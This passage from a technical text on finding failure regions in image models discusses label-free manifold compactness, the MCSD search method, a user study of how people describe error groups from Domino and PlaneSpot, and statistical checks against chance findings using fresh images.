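Benchmark designers can only plant failures that the benchmark's labels describe. Yu and colleagues object that the evaluation therefore depends on the quality of those labels, which may miss important patterns. *GH-ESD* raises a similar objection to benchmarks built on artificial shortcuts.

As an alternative, Yu and colleagues propose to measure a group's coherence without any labels. They compute CLIP embeddings of all the images and link each image to its k nearest neighbours. Let q_ij be 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The *manifold compactness* of a group S is the average number of links from its images to others in the group:

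$$\text{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

Suppose k is 3 and a group has four images. If each image's three nearest neighbours are the other three, the group has 12 internal links and scores 3, the maximum. With only four internal links, it scores 1. Larger groups tend to score higher, so comparisons should use groups of equal size.

A good measure of compactness should rise as a group becomes more specific. On CelebA, compactness rose from 0.07 for samples of all faces to 0.35 for people with blond hair and 0.38 for women with blond hair. Variance, a more common measure of spread, should fall instead, but it was higher for blond men than for blond people in general.

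Their search method, MCSD, looks for a group with both high loss and many internal links:

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n,\;\; 0 \le w_i \le 1$$

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on image i, w_i is how strongly the image belongs to the group, n is the number of images, α limits the group's size and λ sets the importance of coherence. Computing the losses requires correct labels, but measuring the compactness doesn't.

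The next table gives Precision@10 on the public part of the Domino benchmark, with the compactness of each method's groups in brackets.

| Method | Shortcut | Rare subtype | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% (4.78) | 28.7% (2.67) | 43.2% (4.20) |
| Domino | 36.2% (4.14) | 52.5% (4.06) | 51.7% (5.53) |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% (2.93) | 18.1% (1.59) | 29.4% (3.30) |
| MCSD | 47.4% (6.22) | 61.1% (7.81) | 60.6% (8.71) |

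Compactness ranks the four methods in the same order as Precision@10, except that Spotlight and Domino swap places on shortcuts. This supports compactness as a measure, though four methods are a small sample. MCSD searches for compact groups, so their compactness is weak evidence of quality, and its Precision@10 is better evidence.

PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, comes last here. Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD each came first in the paper that introduced them, so a developer shouldn't choose a method by its rank on a single benchmark.

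Case studies can reveal failures that a dataset's labels don't capture. Yu and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its accuracy on people without blond hair was 98.2% overall but 75.7% on the group that MCSD returned, which was women in photographs with a vintage look. None of CelebA's 40 labels records whether a photograph looks vintage, so researchers couldn't have used those labels to plant this failure in a benchmark or to check whether a method had found it.

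In BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, MCSD's groups of poorly detected pedestrians and traffic lights were made up of night pictures. The detector's average precision on pedestrians, a standard score for object detection, was 71.4% overall and 53.8% in MCSD's group. Spotlight's group of traffic lights had a lower detection score than MCSD's (46.3% against 57.3%) but was less compact.

Compactness requires no labels, so a developer could also calculate it for clusters of unlabelled hard images. It would show which clusters are tight enough to be worth describing, but not whether the model fails on them. Because it relies on CLIP, which has trouble distinguishing look-alikes, a cluster that mixes two similar bird species may look coherent.

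### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Recovering a planted group is useful only if someone can then say what is wrong with the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with experience in machine learning or computer vision could do this.

The researchers trained a network on COCO without planting any errors, then chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four made of random mistakes, for 60 groups in total. The random groups represent what a developer would see by simply looking through errors.

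Each participant examined 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw the 20 most typical images, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. They wrote a description of where the model does badly, selected the images that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people described each group, producing 180 descriptions.

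To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to search COCO for matching pictures and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough pictures to test 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
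|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over randomly chosen mistakes is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's isn't. People were wrong about half the time with PlaneSpot, even though they found its groups as easy to describe as Domino's.

Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The likely reason, as in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example, is that a search that returns only the errors can make a harmless group look like a weakness. Compactness has the same problem, since a group can be very coherent and still lead to the wrong conclusion.

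People also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three participants gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and each gave a different one for 30%. A description from one person, or from one run of a language model, may therefore be only one of several plausible descriptions.

The study was small, and its participants were students looking at everyday objects. Doctors looking at X-rays might describe groups differently. The participants also knew which predictions were wrong, so the results probably overstate what people could do with groups of unlabelled hard images.

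Several participants wanted to test their ideas on more pictures before answering. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for object detectors that allows this. A user types a suspected weakness, and the tool gathers matching detections and calculates how well the detector does on them.

### Chance findings and fresh images

A search that tests many groups will find some bad ones by luck. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images of every kind, so it has no failure regions. A random group of 20 images still has a 3.2% chance of containing eight or more errors, which would put its accuracy at least 20 points below average. If m groups don't overlap, the chance that at least one looks this bad is about

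$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^m$$

This comes to 28% for 10 groups and 96% for 100, and a search like PRIME's can test far more combinations than that. Methods that deliberately collect errors make the problem worse, because they don't pick their images at random.

One remedy is to set a stricter threshold with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across 100 groups then allows only 0.05% for each, so a group of 20 would need at least 12 errors to be flagged. A real failure region with 50% accuracy has only a 25% chance of producing that many, so the developer would miss about three-quarters of such regions.

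Testing on new images is usually a better remedy. The developer keeps the looser threshold of eight errors for the search, then tests each suspicious group on 20 new images. Out of 100 harmless groups, about three pass the first test, and there is only about a 10% chance that any of them also passes the second. The real region with 50% accuracy has a 75% chance of passing both. Using more than 20 new images would improve the odds.

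The new images should match the description, not just fall into the same cluster. In the earlier example of misclassified Dalmatians described as "dogs on grass", new images from the same cluster would also have a high error rate, which would seem to confirm the description. A new sample of dogs on grass, most of them other breeds, would reveal the mistake.

How the developer finds the fresh images also affects the results. Johnson and colleagues noticed that CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. Their network recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 pictures CLIP ranked highest for "broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli in the test set. Comparing CLIP's best matches for a description with the whole class could therefore hide a real weakness, so they compared two CLIP samples instead.

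The wording of the search can also change the result. In a small test with five descriptions, Johnson and colleagues also ranked pictures by how much better they matched the full description than the object's name alone. The network was right on 30% of the matching pictures from this search, compared with 47% from the ordinary search. The ranking of the three sources of groups stayed the same in their checks, but the conclusion about a single description could easily change.

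This kind of check is practical even when the original collection has no labels. The search by Csurka and colleagues returns at most 45 sentences by default, so testing each on 40 new images would require at most 1,800 labelled images. Labelling that many is a modest amount of work for a classifier, but for segmentation someone would have to outline the objects in every image, so a developer may prefer to check only the most worrying sentences.

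Suspected failures on rare categories are the hardest to confirm. Johnson and colleagues searched three quarters of COCO but couldn't find 15 matching pictures for 44 of their 180 descriptions. A developer who suspects a weakness on an unseen category will often have to collect new photographs of it to test this.
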